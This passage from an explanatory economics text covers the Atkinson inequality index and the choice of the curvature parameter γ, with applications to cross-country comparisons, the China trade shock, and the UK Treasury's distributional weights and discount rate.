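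The standard deviation of logarithms can even rise when a transfer from rich to poor reduces inequality. Schwartz and Winship, in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, imagine nine people with $1 each and a tenth with $1 million. If the millionaire gives half the money to one of the others, the measure rises from 1.80 to 2.28.

The British economist Hugh Dalton had already argued in 1920 that inequality should be measured by the loss of welfare it causes. Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017), in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*, recount that Corrado Gini, who devised the Gini coefficient, replied that his own methods were meant to measure incomes, not welfare. Dalton's formula was one minus the ratio of actual welfare to the welfare that the same total income would produce if shared equally. Its weakness is that the result depends on the zero point of utility. With logarithmic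 utility and incomes of 100 and 25, the formula gives a loss of 5 per cent. If the same incomes are recorded in hundreds, as 1 and 0.25, their logarithms are zero or negative and the formula gives a loss of minus 47 per cent.

### From risk to inequality

Atkinson avoided this problem by borrowing an idea from the theory of risk. Someone who faces an even chance of receiving 100 or 25 can name a guaranteed sum that would be just as good as the gamble. Similarly, if half the people in a society have 100 and half have 25, there is a sum that would give the same social welfare if everyone had it. This sum is called the equally distributed equivalent. Because it is an amount of money, it does not depend on the unit or zero point of utility.

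Although u describes a gambler's preferences in the theory of risk, Aaberge and colleagues explain that here it describes how a planner values incomes going to different people, and need not represent anybody's happiness. *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency* (Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan, 2017) warns, as Adler does, against treating risk aversion as aversion to inequality.

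The analogy also suggested the shape of u. Atkinson wanted measured inequality to stay the same when all incomes rise in the same proportion, which parallels constant relative risk aversion. If the welfare function is a sum, only the CRRA family meets this condition. The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969, but Atkinson learned of them only after a journal had accepted his own paper.

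The equally distributed equivalent, c*, is a generalised mean. Its formula raises each income to the power 1−γ, takes the average and then undoes the power, which gives the geometric mean in the limit at γ = 1. The Atkinson index compares c* with mean income m:

A = 1 − c*/m

An index of 0.20 means that a society could lose 20 per cent of its income and be no worse off, provided it shared the rest equally. For incomes of 100 and 25, with a mean of 62.5, the results are:

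- At γ = 0.5, c* = ((10 + 5)/2)² = 56.25 and A = 0.10.
- At γ = 1, c* = √(100 × 25) = 50 and A = 0.20.
- At γ = 2, c* = 2/(1/100 + 1/25) = 40 and A = 0.36.

Rearranging the definition gives c* = m(1 − A), which separates welfare into mean income and equality. Creedy uses this to express changes in inequality as equivalent changes in mean income. A rise in the index from 0.25 to 0.30, for example, cancels out a rise of about 7 per cent in mean income. In the earlier reform from (100, 25) to (130, 22), mean income rises by 22 per cent. This outweighs the rise in the index at γ = 1, from 0.20 to 0.30, but not the rise at γ = 2, from 0.36 to 0.50.

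### Twelve countries around 1950

Atkinson applied the index to international data, and Creedy reports that the ranking of the countries changed substantially as γ rose. Schwartz and Winship later calculated the index themselves for 12 countries at γ = 0.5, 1 and 2. They used income shares from around 1950 that Simon Kuznets published in a 1963 study, which Atkinson also cites. The table lists the countries from most to least equal at γ = 0.5.

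| Country | Income share of poorest fifth (%) | Income share of richest 5% (%) | Index at γ = 0.5 | Index at γ = 1 | Index at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 5.4 | 20.9 | 0.122 | 0.224 | 0.384 |
| United States | 4.8 | 20.4 | 0.130 | 0.242 | 0.420 |
| Italy | 6.1 | 24.1 | 0.138 | 0.242 | 0.380 |
| Puerto Rico | 5.6 | 23.4 | 0.144 | 0.256 | 0.408 |
| Denmark | 3.4 | 20.1 | 0.151 | 0.292 | 0.520 |
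| Sweden | 3.2 | 20.1 | 0.156 | 0.303 | 0.540 |
| Netherlands | 4.2 | 24.6 | 0.161 | 0.290 | 0.478 |
| West Germany | 4.0 | 23.6 | 0.163 | 0.299 | 0.498 |
| Barbados | 3.6 | 22.3 | 0.170 | 0.315 | 0.524 |
| Ceylon | 5.1 | 31.0 | 0.188 | 0.311 | 0.457 |
| India | 7.8 | 33.5 | 0.188 | 0.295 | 0.397 |
| Mexico | 4.4 | 37.0 | 0.251 | 0.401 | 0.550 |

India is near the bottom at γ = 0.5 and third at γ = 2, while Sweden falls from sixth to eleventh. The richest 5 per cent of Indians received a third of all income, but the poorest fifth also had a larger share than in any other country on the list. Sweden had the smallest share for the poorest fifth and, with Denmark, the smallest for the richest 5 per cent. These income shares imply that India passes Sweden at γ of about 0.93 and the United States at about 1.75. Even Mexico, which is last in every column, passes Sweden at about 2.1. Of the 66 pairs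 of countries, 20 change order between γ = 0.5 and γ = 2, excluding India and Ceylon, which are tied at 0.5.

Schwartz and Winship also looked for the values of γ that bring the index closest to the older measures. On these data, the Gini coefficient and the index order at most two pairs of countries differently when γ is between 0.55 and 0.95. The standard deviation of logarithms gives exactly the same ranking as the index when γ is between 1.81 and 1.84. Kuznets had noticed that the richer countries were more equal than the poorer ones by the Gini, but about as unequal by the standard deviation of logarithms. He inferred that economic development went with less inequality at the top of the distribution and made no difference at the bottom.

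At high γ the ranking is only as reliable as the income figures for the poorest. At γ = 2 the formula averages the inverses of incomes, and the poorest fifth accounts for 57 per cent of the Swedish total. If that fifth's true income share were 4.2 per cent instead of 3.2, with the extra percentage point coming from the richest 5 per cent, Sweden's index would fall from 0.54 to 0.47 and it would move from eleventh place to seventh. The calculation also treats everyone within a fifth as having the same income, so it misses the very poorest people, whose incomes affect the index most at high γ.

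### When every observer must agree

For some pairs of countries, the choice of γ doesn't change the ranking. A Lorenz curve shows the share of total income going to the poorest 10 per cent of people, the poorest 20 per cent and so on up to everyone. The poorest 20, 40 and 60 per cent had 5.4, 16.7 and 33.3 per cent of income in Great Britain, and 4.4, 11.3 and 21.2 per cent in Mexico. The British curve lies above the Mexican one throughout, so Great Britain ranks as more equal for every positive γ.

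Atkinson showed that if mean incomes are the same, everyone who dislikes inequality must then prefer the higher curve, because moving money from richer people to poorer people can turn the lower curve into the higher one. Each transfer raises total welfare under any u whose slope falls as income rises, whether or not u belongs to the CRRA family. Dividing each country's incomes by their mean extends the result to countries with different means, but only for comparing inequality. Great Britain was therefore more equal than Mexico at every γ above zero.

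If two countries' Lorenz curves cross, two people who both dislike inequality can disagree about how to rank the countries. For example, each might count a person's income only up to some ceiling. The one with a low ceiling favours the country where the poorest have a larger share, while the one with a high ceiling favours the country where the richest have a smaller share. In Kuznets's data, 50 of the 66 pairs of curves cross, so agreement is certain on only 16 pairs.

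Crossing curves do not always produce a reversal within the CRRA family, however. Schwartz and Winship explain that when two curves cross exactly once, the country whose curve is higher at the bottom counts as more equal for all γ above a single cutoff. The cutoff may be negative. The curves for Italy and West Germany cross once, and Italy's is higher at the bottom. Italy is also more equal by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of income divided by its mean), at 0.976 against 0.985. This measure ranks countries in the same order as γ = −1 would, so the cutoff must be below −1, and Italy is more equal at every positive γ.

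An observer who dislikes inequality would rank West Germany as more equal only if they cared more, over some range of incomes, about a transfer between two fairly rich people than about the same transfer between two poorer people the same distance apart, which few people do. *More on the measurement of inequality* (Atkinson 2008), written in 1973, studies which comparisons are possible when Lorenz curves cross. Its method, third-order stochastic dominance, in effect rules out such observers.

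### Adding average income

People who agree on which of two countries is more equal may still disagree about which has higher welfare, because the more equal country may be poorer. Gaspar and colleagues calculate equally distributed equivalents for 139 countries in 2015, mostly from household surveys, and adjust them for price differences.

| Country | Mean income ($) | Equivalent at γ = 0.5 | Equivalent at γ = 1.5 | Equivalent at γ = 2 |
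|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24,128 | 20,880 | 14,404 | 7,985 |
| Sweden | 18,495 | 17,470 | 15,478 | 14,102 |
| United Kingdom | 18,176 | 16,373 | 13,141 | 10,623 |
| South Africa | 4,366 | 2,848 | 1,323 | 931 |
| Albania | 2,835 | 2,646 | 2,305 | 2,151 |

As γ rises from 0.5 to 1.5, Sweden overtakes the United States and Albania overtakes South Africa. The United Kingdom overtakes the United States between 1.5 and 2. Even at γ = 2, most of the variation across the 139 countries comes from mean income.

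The American figure nearly halves between γ = 1.5 and γ = 2, while the Swedish one falls by only 9 per cent. The steep American drop probably reflects a small number of very low recorded incomes. If everyone in a country has the same income except for one person in a thousand, whose recorded income is a thousandth of everyone else's, those low incomes reduce the equivalent by 0.7 per cent at γ = 1 and by half at γ = 2. Some people with almost no recorded income are destitute, but others may have had a bad year in business or, as Gaspar and colleagues note of some self-employed people, may have reported less than they earned. An analyst who uses γ = 2 therefore has to decide how to treat these records before comparing countries.

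### Okun's leaky bucket

To choose between these rankings, readers need a way to find their own γ. The best-known test is Okun's leaky bucket, which Freeman and Groom also use. Creedy traces the idea to Atkinson's 1970 paper, but people usually associate it with Okun's 1975 version, which Gaspar and colleagues describe. One family has an income of $45,000 and four families have $5,000 each. The government can tax the rich family $4,000 and divide the money among the poor ones, but some of it leaks away through administrative costs and weaker incentives to work. The test is to decide how large a leak you would accept. Okun would accept 60 per cent.

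For a small transfer from someone with income c_R to someone with income c_P, the largest tolerable leak b, as a fraction of the amount taken, follows from the rate of exchange between the two incomes:

b = 1 − (c_P/c_R)^γ

and solving for γ gives

γ = ln(1/(1−b)) / ln(c_R/c_P)

For a twofold gap, this gives the leaks already listed: 50, 58, 65 and 75 per cent at γ = 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 2. Okun's rich family had nine times as much as each poor one, so his answer of 60 per cent implies a γ of only 0.42. (The exact figure for a tax of $4,000 is 0.43.)

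Trying the test with more than one income gap helps check whether a person's answers fit a constant γ. Someone who accepts a leak of up to 60 per cent when the gap is twofold has a γ of 1.32, and should accept a leak of nearly 95 per cent when the gap is ninefold. Someone who finds the first leak reasonable and the second absurd either does not have a constant γ or has not thought hard enough about one of the answers.

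The test assumes that the two people differ only in income, that the observer gives them equal weight and that the leaked money benefits nobody. The last assumption is questionable if part of the leak comes from people working less, because they gain free time. Okun also left out any effect of the tax on later growth. Some people reject the transfer even when the leak is small because they think the rich are entitled to what they earn. The formula gives such people a low γ, although their objection has nothing to do with how much an extra pound is worth to the poor.

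The leaky bucket normally concerns a small transfer, while the equally distributed equivalent describes a transfer that continues until incomes are equal. With incomes of 100 and 25 and γ = 1, the equivalent is 50. To reach it, the richer person gives up 50 and the poorer one receives 25, so half the money can leak away without lowering welfare. For the first pound alone, the tolerable leak is 75 per cent, because later pounds do less good as the gap narrows. Okun's 60 per cent leak is acceptable for a small transfer between one rich and one poor family if γ is at least 0.42. With the same leak, continuing until both families have about $16,400 is acceptable only if γ is at least 0.85.

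In a Finnish survey that Gaspar and colleagues cite, the median respondent's γ was below 0.5 when the question was about a leaky transfer, and 3 or more when the same people chose between income distributions. For someone with a constant γ, questions about small transfers and whole distributions should give the same value.

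## Import competition: industries that gain and industries that lose

The welfare sum also applies to changes within one country, such as opening an industry to imports. Suppose a country spends £100 million a year on cloth and makes £80 million of it at home. A cheaper foreign producer then pushes the price down by 10 per cent. Consumers save about £10 million, and the home industry earns about £8 million less for the same amount of cloth. The country is £2 million better off, and slightly more once some mill workers find other jobs. But everyone who buys cloth shares the saving, while the loss falls on people in the mills and the towns around them.

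Suppose the consumers all have the same income and the mill workers earn three quarters of it. A pound lost by the mill workers then counts as much as (4/3)^γ pounds saved by consumers, so cheap cloth lowers welfare if γ is above 0.78. This threshold is low because the consumers' total gain is not much larger than the workers' total loss.

A tariff has the opposite effects, except that the government also collects revenue. *Tariffs in 2025* (Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal, 2026) reports that the United States raised its average tariff from 2.4 to 9.6 per cent that year, which took protection to its highest level in eighty years.

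Much of the evidence on who loses from imports comes from the "China shock", the surge in US imports from China after the United States granted it permanent normal trade relations in 2000. Textiles, furniture and home electronics were among the industries that struggled to compete, according to Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*.

### How workers sort across industries

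*Slicing the Pie* (Galle, Rodríguez-Clare and Yi, 2021) estimates how this surge affected welfare between 2000 and 2007. It divides American workers among 722 commuting zones, which are local labour markets, and treats each zone as one group in the welfare sum. Within a zone, each person works in one of 13 manufacturing industries or in a fourteenth that covers almost everything else.

Each worker in the model has a different productivity in each industry, drawn at random, and takes the job that pays best. When imports push down wages in textiles, workers who are nearly as good at something else leave, while those who are much better at textiles stay and accept lower pay. A parameter κ describes how similar a typical worker's productivities are. As κ approaches 1, the welfare effects become the same as if nobody could change industry. When κ is very large, workers move so easily that every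 zone gains equally.

The welfare of a zone changes by the factor

A × Π_s (π′_s/π_s)^(−β_s/κ)

where A is the gain from cheaper goods at given wages, which is the same everywhere. β_s is the share of national spending that goes to industry s, and π_s and π′_s are the industry's shares of the zone's employment before and after the shock. Take a town with 30 per cent of its workers in textiles, in a country that spends 10 per cent of its income on them. If imports cut the town's textile share to 25 per cent and the rest move to other industries, the second factor is 0.971 at κ = 1.5, so the town loses 2.9 per cent before counting the gain from cheaper goods. The more a zone depends on an industry that shrinks, the more it loses.

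To estimate κ, Galle and colleagues compare zones. They use China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the movement out of manufacturing that Chinese competition caused. In one version, if the non-manufacturing share of employment rose by 1 per cent more in one zone than in another, average earnings in the first zone fell by 0.64 per cent relative to the second. This implies a κ of 1.56. Other versions give values between 1.42 and 2.79, and the main results use 1.5.

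They then raise Chinese productivity in each industry until the model reproduces the increase in American spending on Chinese goods that they attribute to China's growth.

| κ | Change in total US real income | Worst-hit zone | Zone that gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | +0.24% | −1.73% | +2.32% |
| 1.5 | +0.22% | −1.42% | +1.64% |
| 3 | +0.20% | −0.90% | +0.97% |
| Very large | +0.20% | +0.20% | +0.20% |

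The estimate of κ hardly affects the total, but it largely determines how unequal the effects are. At κ = 1.5, zones with about 16 per cent of the population lose. Many of the zones that do badly are in Appalachia and the North East. The unweighted average gain across zones is 0.27 per cent, and the worst loss is about five times as large. In the version Galle and colleagues published in 2023, the worst loss is up to four times the average gain.

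### Why curvature changes the total so little

Galle and colleagues then apply Atkinson's welfare function to the 722 zones. The adjusted gain is approximately a weighted average of the zones' percentage gains. The weights, as for the regional carbon prices, are population times c^(1−γ), where c is income per worker. The adjusted gain is 0.22 per cent at γ = 0 and about 0.19 per cent for γ between 1 and 3, the range they consider plausible.

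The welfare sum is positive at every γ, so the verdict never reverses. As γ increases, the gain falls a little at first because the shock hit poorer zones slightly harder on average. Above γ = 3 the gain rises again, and at very high values it exceeds 0.22 per cent, because the very poorest zones face less import competition after the shock.

A shock can therefore ruin some places and enrich others while the total barely changes with γ, as long as the losers include rich and poor places in similar proportions.

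For American trade as a whole, raising γ increases the gain. Galle and colleagues estimate that the United States gains 1.56 per cent compared with no trade, with zones ranging from a loss of 4.19 per cent to a gain of 2.97 per cent. Textile areas do worst. But most of the poorest zones have little manufacturing to lose, so trade reduces inequality between zones and the adjusted gain is higher than the unadjusted one.

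These results hold under several changes to the model. The gain from the China shock rises to 0.37 per cent when industries can buy inputs from each other, and is 0.21 per cent when the model allows for unemployment and for people leaving the labour force. When Galle and colleagues split each zone's workers by education and by age or gender, the zone still explains 85 per cent of the differences in gains and losses.

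### People and places

More seriously, the welfare sum treats everyone in a zone as sharing its average percentage gain or loss. Most of Galle and colleagues' estimates show no statistically significant increase in inequality within zones. But they acknowledge that their analysis doesn't measure effects on individuals and leaves out the great harm that job loss does to families.

Concentrated losses of this kind could change the verdict. Suppose everyone starts with the same income, and 1 per cent of workers permanently lose 30 per cent of it while everyone else gains about 0.5 per cent, so that the average gain is 0.22 per cent. The equally distributed equivalent rises by 0.16 per cent at γ = 1 and by 0.09 per cent at γ = 2, and at γ = 3 the gain has disappeared. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show that the welfare change summed over places can be positive at every γ while the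 change summed over people turns negative within the usual range of γ.

Following places instead of people can also make a recovery look better than it was. Dorn, Hanson and colleagues found in 2025 that in the places most exposed to trade, workers entering other industries after 2010 more than made up for the lost factory jobs. But the people who were working there when the shock came did not fully recover their lost earnings, and most neither retired nor moved away.

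Kim and Vogel (2020), in *Trade and Welfare (Across Local Labor Markets)*, group workers by the zone where they started. They estimate that normal trade relations with China lowered welfare in a highly exposed zone (at the 90th percentile) by 3.1 percentage points relative to a little-exposed one (at the 10th percentile). That is as wide as the gap between the worst and best zones in *Slicing the Pie*. A 2026 version by Kim, Vogel and Yi also accounts for the benefits of a job or a place that do not show up in pay. Calculating a welfare sum requires the average zone's gain as well as the differences between zones.

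Effects on consumers seem less likely to change the ranking. Galle and colleagues assume that Chinese goods lowered prices equally for everyone. *Oh, Give Me a Home (Trade Share)*, a 2025 working paper, compares Americans by age, race, marital status, education and whether they live in a city, and finds that import prices held down inflation for every group between 1996 and 2018. In *Trading off the Income Gains and the Inequality Costs of Trade Policy*, Artuc, Porto and Rijkers (2019) count households' gains and losses both as earners and as consumers before applying Atkinson's function.

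The same method applies to automation. *The Unequal Effects of Trade and Automation across Local Labor Markets* (Galle and Lorentzen, 2024) extends the model of workers sorting across industries to include machines that replace labour. Automation, like import competition, reduces the demand for labour in particular industries and lowers relative incomes in the zones that specialise in them. The effect on the welfare sum again depends on whether those zones are rich or poor.

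### When the gains go to the top

Antràs, de Gortari and Itskhoki (2017), in *Globalization, inequality and welfare*, study a different source of inequality. In their model, only the most productive people find it worthwhile to pay the fixed costs of selling their work abroad. Everyone benefits from a wider range of goods and services, so nobody loses in absolute terms, but high earners gain by a larger percentage.

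The usual measure of the gains from trade can be corrected in two ways. The correction for inequality reduces mean disposable income by a fraction equal to the Atkinson index, so it depends on the curvature parameter γ.

The second correction is for the cost of redistributing income through taxes, and it does not depend on γ. Antràs and colleagues describe the American tax and transfer system by the formula

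disposable income = k × (market income)^(1−φ)

where φ measures how progressive the system is and k sets the general level of tax. The formula fits the data remarkably well, with a φ of 0.147 in 2007, so a person whose market income was 1 per cent higher had about 0.85 per cent more after taxes and transfers. When trade raises the incomes of high earners, they face higher marginal tax rates and work less than they would under a flat tax, and fewer people find it worthwhile to export. Part of the potential gain is therefore never produced. The size of this effect depends on how strongly people respond to taxes. In the main results, taxable income falls by 0.5 per cent when the share of an extra dollar that people keep falls by 1 per cent.

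They fit the model to American tax returns for 2007 and then reduce trade to either its 1979 share of the economy or zero. The middle row of the table gives their estimates of the gains, and the other rows follow from the size of the two corrections.

| | Gain from the growth of trade since 1979 | Gain from all trade |
|---|---|---|
| Costless redistribution, γ = 0 | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Actual taxes, γ = 0 | 1.1% | 3.2% |
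| Actual taxes, γ = 1 | 0.8% | 2.5% |

When the curvature parameter γ is 1, inequality removes 23 per cent of the gain from trade. At γ = 0.5 it removes between 10 and 20 per cent, and even at γ = 2 it is unlikely to remove more than a third. Costless redistribution would have increased the gains by 10 per cent for the growth in trade since 1979 and by 16 per cent for all trade.

Although nobody loses from trade in this model, the inequality correction is larger than in *Slicing the Pie*, which does have losers. There, the correction removes about 14 per cent of the gain from the China shock. In this model, a person's percentage gain rises systematically with income. Because everyone gains, trade raises the welfare sum at any γ. Antràs and colleagues defend the absence of losers by describing their model as a long-run one that omits a possibly turbulent adjustment period. They accept that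 with losers, a high enough γ would turn the gain into a loss.

They also apply their corrections to the whole change in American incomes between 1979 and 2007, only a small part of which came from trade. Mean real income grew by 1.31 per cent a year. At γ = 0, welfare grew by 1.15 per cent a year, after an allowance for the extra work people did. It grew by 0.64 per cent at γ = 0.5 and 0.24 per cent at γ = 1, but fell by 0.46 per cent at γ = 1.5.

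At γ = 2 the annual fall is 4.23 per cent, which compounds to a 70 per cent loss between 1979 and 2007. It is hard to believe that Americans in 2007 were as badly off as if everyone had lost 70 per cent of their 1979 income. Very low recorded incomes probably dominate the result, as in the international comparison by Gaspar and colleagues.

The verdict on tax policy over these years also depends on γ. In the model, income would have grown by only 0.85 per cent a year if taxes had stayed as progressive as in 1979. At γ = 1, welfare would still have grown faster, by 0.49 per cent a year instead of 0.24, but at γ = 0.5 it would have grown more slowly than it did.

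### Could the winners compensate the losers?

Many economists would count the gains from trade in full. They rely on the Kaldor-Hicks test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. The test is attractive because it doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's, so nobody has to choose a value for γ.

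Antràs and colleagues object that compensation does not help the people who lose from a policy unless it is actually paid. The US programme for workers displaced by trade, Trade Adjustment Assistance, is small. They cite an estimate that in places exposed to Chinese imports, disability insurance payments rose by more than thirty times as much as payments from this programme.

A defender of the test can reply that trade policy should maximise the total and leave redistribution to the tax system, an argument economists also make about regulation. The correction for inequality will not persuade someone with this view, because it assumes a positive γ. The correction for the cost of redistribution is harder to dismiss because it applies even at γ = 0. If taxes are used to redistribute, the calculation should include their cost, as Hicks recognised at the end of his 1939 paper.

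This cost can make full compensation impossible. In the cloth example, consumers gain £10 million and mill workers lose £8 million. If a quarter of every pound is lost in the transfer, consumers would have to give up £10.7 million to compensate the workers fully, which is more than they gained. The policy passes the Kaldor-Hicks test only if less than 20 per cent is lost.

More progressive taxes reduce the correction for inequality but increase the correction for the cost of redistribution. Antràs and colleagues use the more progressive taxes of earlier years to recalculate the gains from all trade. For γ = 1, the table shows the fraction of the gain left after each correction and the product of the two fractions.

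| Progressivity of taxes (φ) | Left after correcting for inequality | Left after correcting for the cost of redistribution | Left after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.147 (2007) | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 0.189 (average, 1979–2007) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 0.241 (1979) | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

About a third of the gain disappears in every row, so someone who uses a γ of 1 cannot justify counting the full gain by pointing out that the tax system already redistributes.

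The correction measures the cost of existing taxes in a model where nobody needs compensation, so it doesn't measure what it would cost to compensate everyone who loses from trade. To test whether the winners from the China shock could have compensated the losers, one would have to combine these tax costs with estimates of individual losses.

The calculations also assume, perhaps wrongly, that taxes stay fixed. In the model, a welfare-maximising government makes taxes slightly less progressive as trade grows, because redistribution becomes more costly. Antràs and colleagues calculate that a government with a γ of 0.386, the value that would make 2007 taxes optimal, would have chosen a φ of 0.152 at 1979 trade levels. When they include this tiny change and judge the outcome at γ = 1, inequality removes 82 per cent of the gain from trade growth instead of 23 per cent.

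## The UK Treasury's weights for income groups and regions

A government needs an official value of γ if it wants to give a pound lost by a mill worker more weight than a pound saved by a consumer. In Britain, HM Treasury sets this value in *The Green Book* (2013), the guide that departments must follow when they propose significant public spending or appraise new regulations. The Treasury published a much shorter edition in February 2026. Analysts who follow the guide add up a proposal's costs and benefits in pounds, and they can also weight those pounds by the incomes of the people who gain and lose.

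In early 2026 the weight for a group was

(national median income / group median income)^γ, with γ = 1.3

Both incomes are equivalised, meaning adjusted for household size and make-up. The weight is the value of an extra pound to the median person in the group, relative to its value to the median person in the country. The table shows how the weight changes with γ.

| Group's median income, relative to the national median | γ = 1 | γ = 1.25 | γ = 1.3 | γ = 1.5 |
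|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.00 | 2.38 | 2.46 | 2.83 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.34 | 1.40 |
| 120% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Twice | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

γ matters more for income groups than for regions, because median incomes differ much less between regions than between rich and poor households. A region at 80 per cent of the national median has a weight between 1.25 and 1.40 whichever value the analyst picks.

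Small differences in weights can still change which of two closely matched schemes ranks higher. Suppose two transport schemes cost the same. One brings benefits of £160 million to a region with income at 120 per cent of the national median, and the other brings £100 million to a region at 80 per cent. At γ = 1 the weighted benefits are £133 million and £125 million, so the richer region's scheme ranks higher. At γ = 1.3 they are £126 million and £134 million, so the poorer region's scheme does. The ranking reverses at γ = 1.16.

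Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, announced a review of the Green Book, the Treasury's guidance, in January 2025 so that places outside London and the South East would be treated fairly. In December 2025 the Treasury asked Freeman and Groom to examine the discount rate, the annual percentage by which the guidance reduces future costs and benefits. One of their questions was whether the rate should vary with a project's location.

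### Two values for similar judgements

The discount rate contains a γ of its own. If consumption per person grows by g per cent a year, marginal utility falls by about γg per cent a year, so a pound is worth less to the richer people of the future. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) adds this wealth effect to 0.5 per cent for impatience and 1 per cent for catastrophic and similar risks:

0.5% + 1.0 × 2.0% + 1.0% = 3.5%

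The Treasury sets γ to 1.0 in these weights, as it has since 2003. The same document cites published estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 but does not explain why it keeps 1.0.

The wealth effect is a distributional weight between people alive at different times. At 2 per cent growth, average consumption doubles in 35 years, so the wealth effect alone led the Treasury to count a pound for the average person then as 50 pence today. But it counted a pound for somebody alive today with twice the median income as 41 pence. One could defend the difference by arguing that inequality between neighbours is worse than inequality between generations, but the guidance did not.

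Using both values of γ in one appraisal can raise the value of a pound to someone who is exactly as poor as before. If a person's consumption stays at £15,000 while the national average doubles, the growth part of the discount rate halves the value of a pound to them. But they are now further below the average, so their distributional weight rises by a factor of 2^1.3, or 2.46. Together, the two changes raise the value of the pound by 23 per cent. With one γ for both purposes, the changes cancel, and only impatience and risk reduce the value of the later pound. Someone who thinks poverty is worse in a richer country may welcome the increase, but Freeman and Groom argue that the guidance should then state this view as part of its welfare objective.

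The two values also do not fit into a single social welfare function unless the analyst treats mean consumption as fixed. If policies can change the mean, an extra pound for Ann changes the weight on Bob's pounds by a different amount than an extra pound for Bob changes the weight on Ann's, so the combined value of two policies can depend on which one the analyst counts first.

Another mismatch is that the discount rate follows the growth of mean consumption, while the weights refer to median income. Suppose the mean grows by 2.0 per cent a year and the median by 1.6 per cent, as in an illustration by Freeman and Groom. A benefit measured relative to the median person should then lose value more slowly than the standard rate implies, and after 30 years should be worth about an eighth more. Freeman and Groom cite evidence that median incomes in Britain have lagged behind the mean for about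 three decades.

Those who would leave redistribution to the tax system, as is often argued in trade policy, also object that any choice of distributional weights is subjective. Freeman and Groom reply that the Treasury already uses subjective weights whenever it discounts. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts the Treasury's way of setting the discount rate, but a weaker one to someone who would take the rate from financial markets. In June 2026 index-linked government bonds paid around 2 per cent above inflation at most maturities, which would provide a risk-free rate without any judgement about γ.

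### What taxes imply about γ

Freeman and Groom then had to find one value for both purposes. Much of their British evidence comes from a study Groom had published with the economist David Maddison. The table lists that study along with other estimates considered in the review.

| Evidence | Estimate of γ |
|---|---|
| Recent UK income tax schedule | 1.52 |
| UK income tax schedules, 1949–2010 | 1.57 |
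| Saving: national consumption and interest rates | 1.58 |
| Purchases of insurance | 2.19 |
| Reported wellbeing | 1.32 |
| Groom and Maddison's pooled estimate | 1.53 |
| Survey of economists (Drupp and colleagues, 2018) | mean 1.35, median 1 |
| Survey of philosophers (Nesje and colleagues, 2023) | median 1.25 |
| The review's own survey | median 1, experts' median 1.4 |

The tax estimates assume that governments design income tax so that everyone gives up the same amount of utility. Let y be income before tax and T(y) the tax on it. Equal sacrifice means that

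u(y) − u(y − T(y)) = k

with the same k at every income. Since k is constant, the derivative of the left side with respect to y is zero:

u′(y) = u′(y − T(y)) · (1 − T′(y))

where T′(y) is the marginal tax rate, the tax on one more pound. With CRRA utility, u′(y) = y^(−γ). Substituting this and dividing by (y − T(y))^(−γ) gives

(1 − T(y)/y)^γ = 1 − T′(y)

and taking logarithms,

γ = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

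If someone pays 20 per cent of their income in tax (the average rate) and 30 per cent of an extra pound (the marginal rate), the implied γ is ln 0.7/ln 0.8 = 1.60. If everyone pays the same percentage of their income, the two rates are equal and γ is 1. If everyone pays the same number of pounds, the marginal rate and γ are both zero.

The formula also gives the tax rates that equal sacrifice requires at a given γ. If a person on £20,000 pays 10 per cent, a person on £80,000 must pay 10 per cent at γ = 1, 19 per cent at γ = 1.5 and 31 per cent at γ = 2.

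Freeman and Groom value this evidence because tax schedules are collective decisions about who should bear a burden, and parliaments keep them in place for years. But governments also set taxes to raise revenue, preserve incentives to work, limit avoidance and win votes. Testing whether a government aims at equal sacrifice also requires first assuming a utility function.

That assumption has a large effect on the answer, because it gives a γ above 1 for any tax whose marginal rate exceeds its average rate, whatever the government was trying to do. Antràs and colleagues instead assumed that the government was maximising welfare, and a γ of 0.386 was enough to explain American taxes in 2007. Putting their formula for the same taxes into the equal-sacrifice equation gives a γ of 2.5 for someone with an average tax rate of 10 per cent, 1.7 at 20 per cent and 1.4 at 30 per cent. The taxes therefore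 do not impose equal sacrifice at any single γ, and even the lowest of these three values is more than three times 0.386.

### Saving, insurance and reported wellbeing

Evidence from saving relies on the way people spread their spending over time. When interest rates rise, postponing consumption becomes more rewarding. A person with a high γ dislikes uneven consumption and responds little. In the simplest model,

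growth of consumption ≈ (interest rate − rate of impatience) / γ

Groom and Maddison's estimate of 1.58 implies that an extra percentage point of interest raises consumption growth by 0.63 points. They used figures for the whole British economy, which combine households that differ in age, expectations and access to credit. A family that cannot borrow may not respond to interest rates at all, for reasons unrelated to its marginal utility.

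Insurance data give the highest estimate of γ. Insurers charge more than they expect to pay out, so customers are paying to reduce their risk. For a given mark-up, people with a higher γ insure a larger share of their wealth. Groom and Maddison applied this to British data on wealth and on insurance other than life and health cover. But people also buy insurance because they misjudge the odds, and go without it because they are short of cash or distrust the insurer. Even a perfect estimate would measure only how much people dislike risk to their own wealth, which Adler and Hammitt both warn is different from how much a pound is worth to a poorer person.

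Surveys of wellbeing come closest to measuring marginal utility directly. In 2008, Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell used reported life satisfaction at different incomes to estimate γ, and obtained 1.32 from their British data. At that value, each doubling of income adds about 80 per cent as much satisfaction as the one before, whereas under logarithmic utility (γ = 1) every doubling adds the same amount. The confidence interval for the British estimate includes 1, so these data alone cannot rule out logarithmic utility.

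This method assumes that people use the answer scale the same way. If very satisfied people hesitate to give the top score, reported satisfaction will level off at high incomes even where wellbeing does not, and the estimate of γ will be too high. People may also get used to a higher income, and people with different incomes may differ in health and other circumstances.

Groom and Maddison pooled the estimates first by assuming that every method measures the same number, which gave 1.53 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.44 to 1.61). They then let the true value differ between methods and got 1.59 (1.36 to 1.83). Both intervals exclude 1. Without the insurance estimates, the pooled figure is 1.51.

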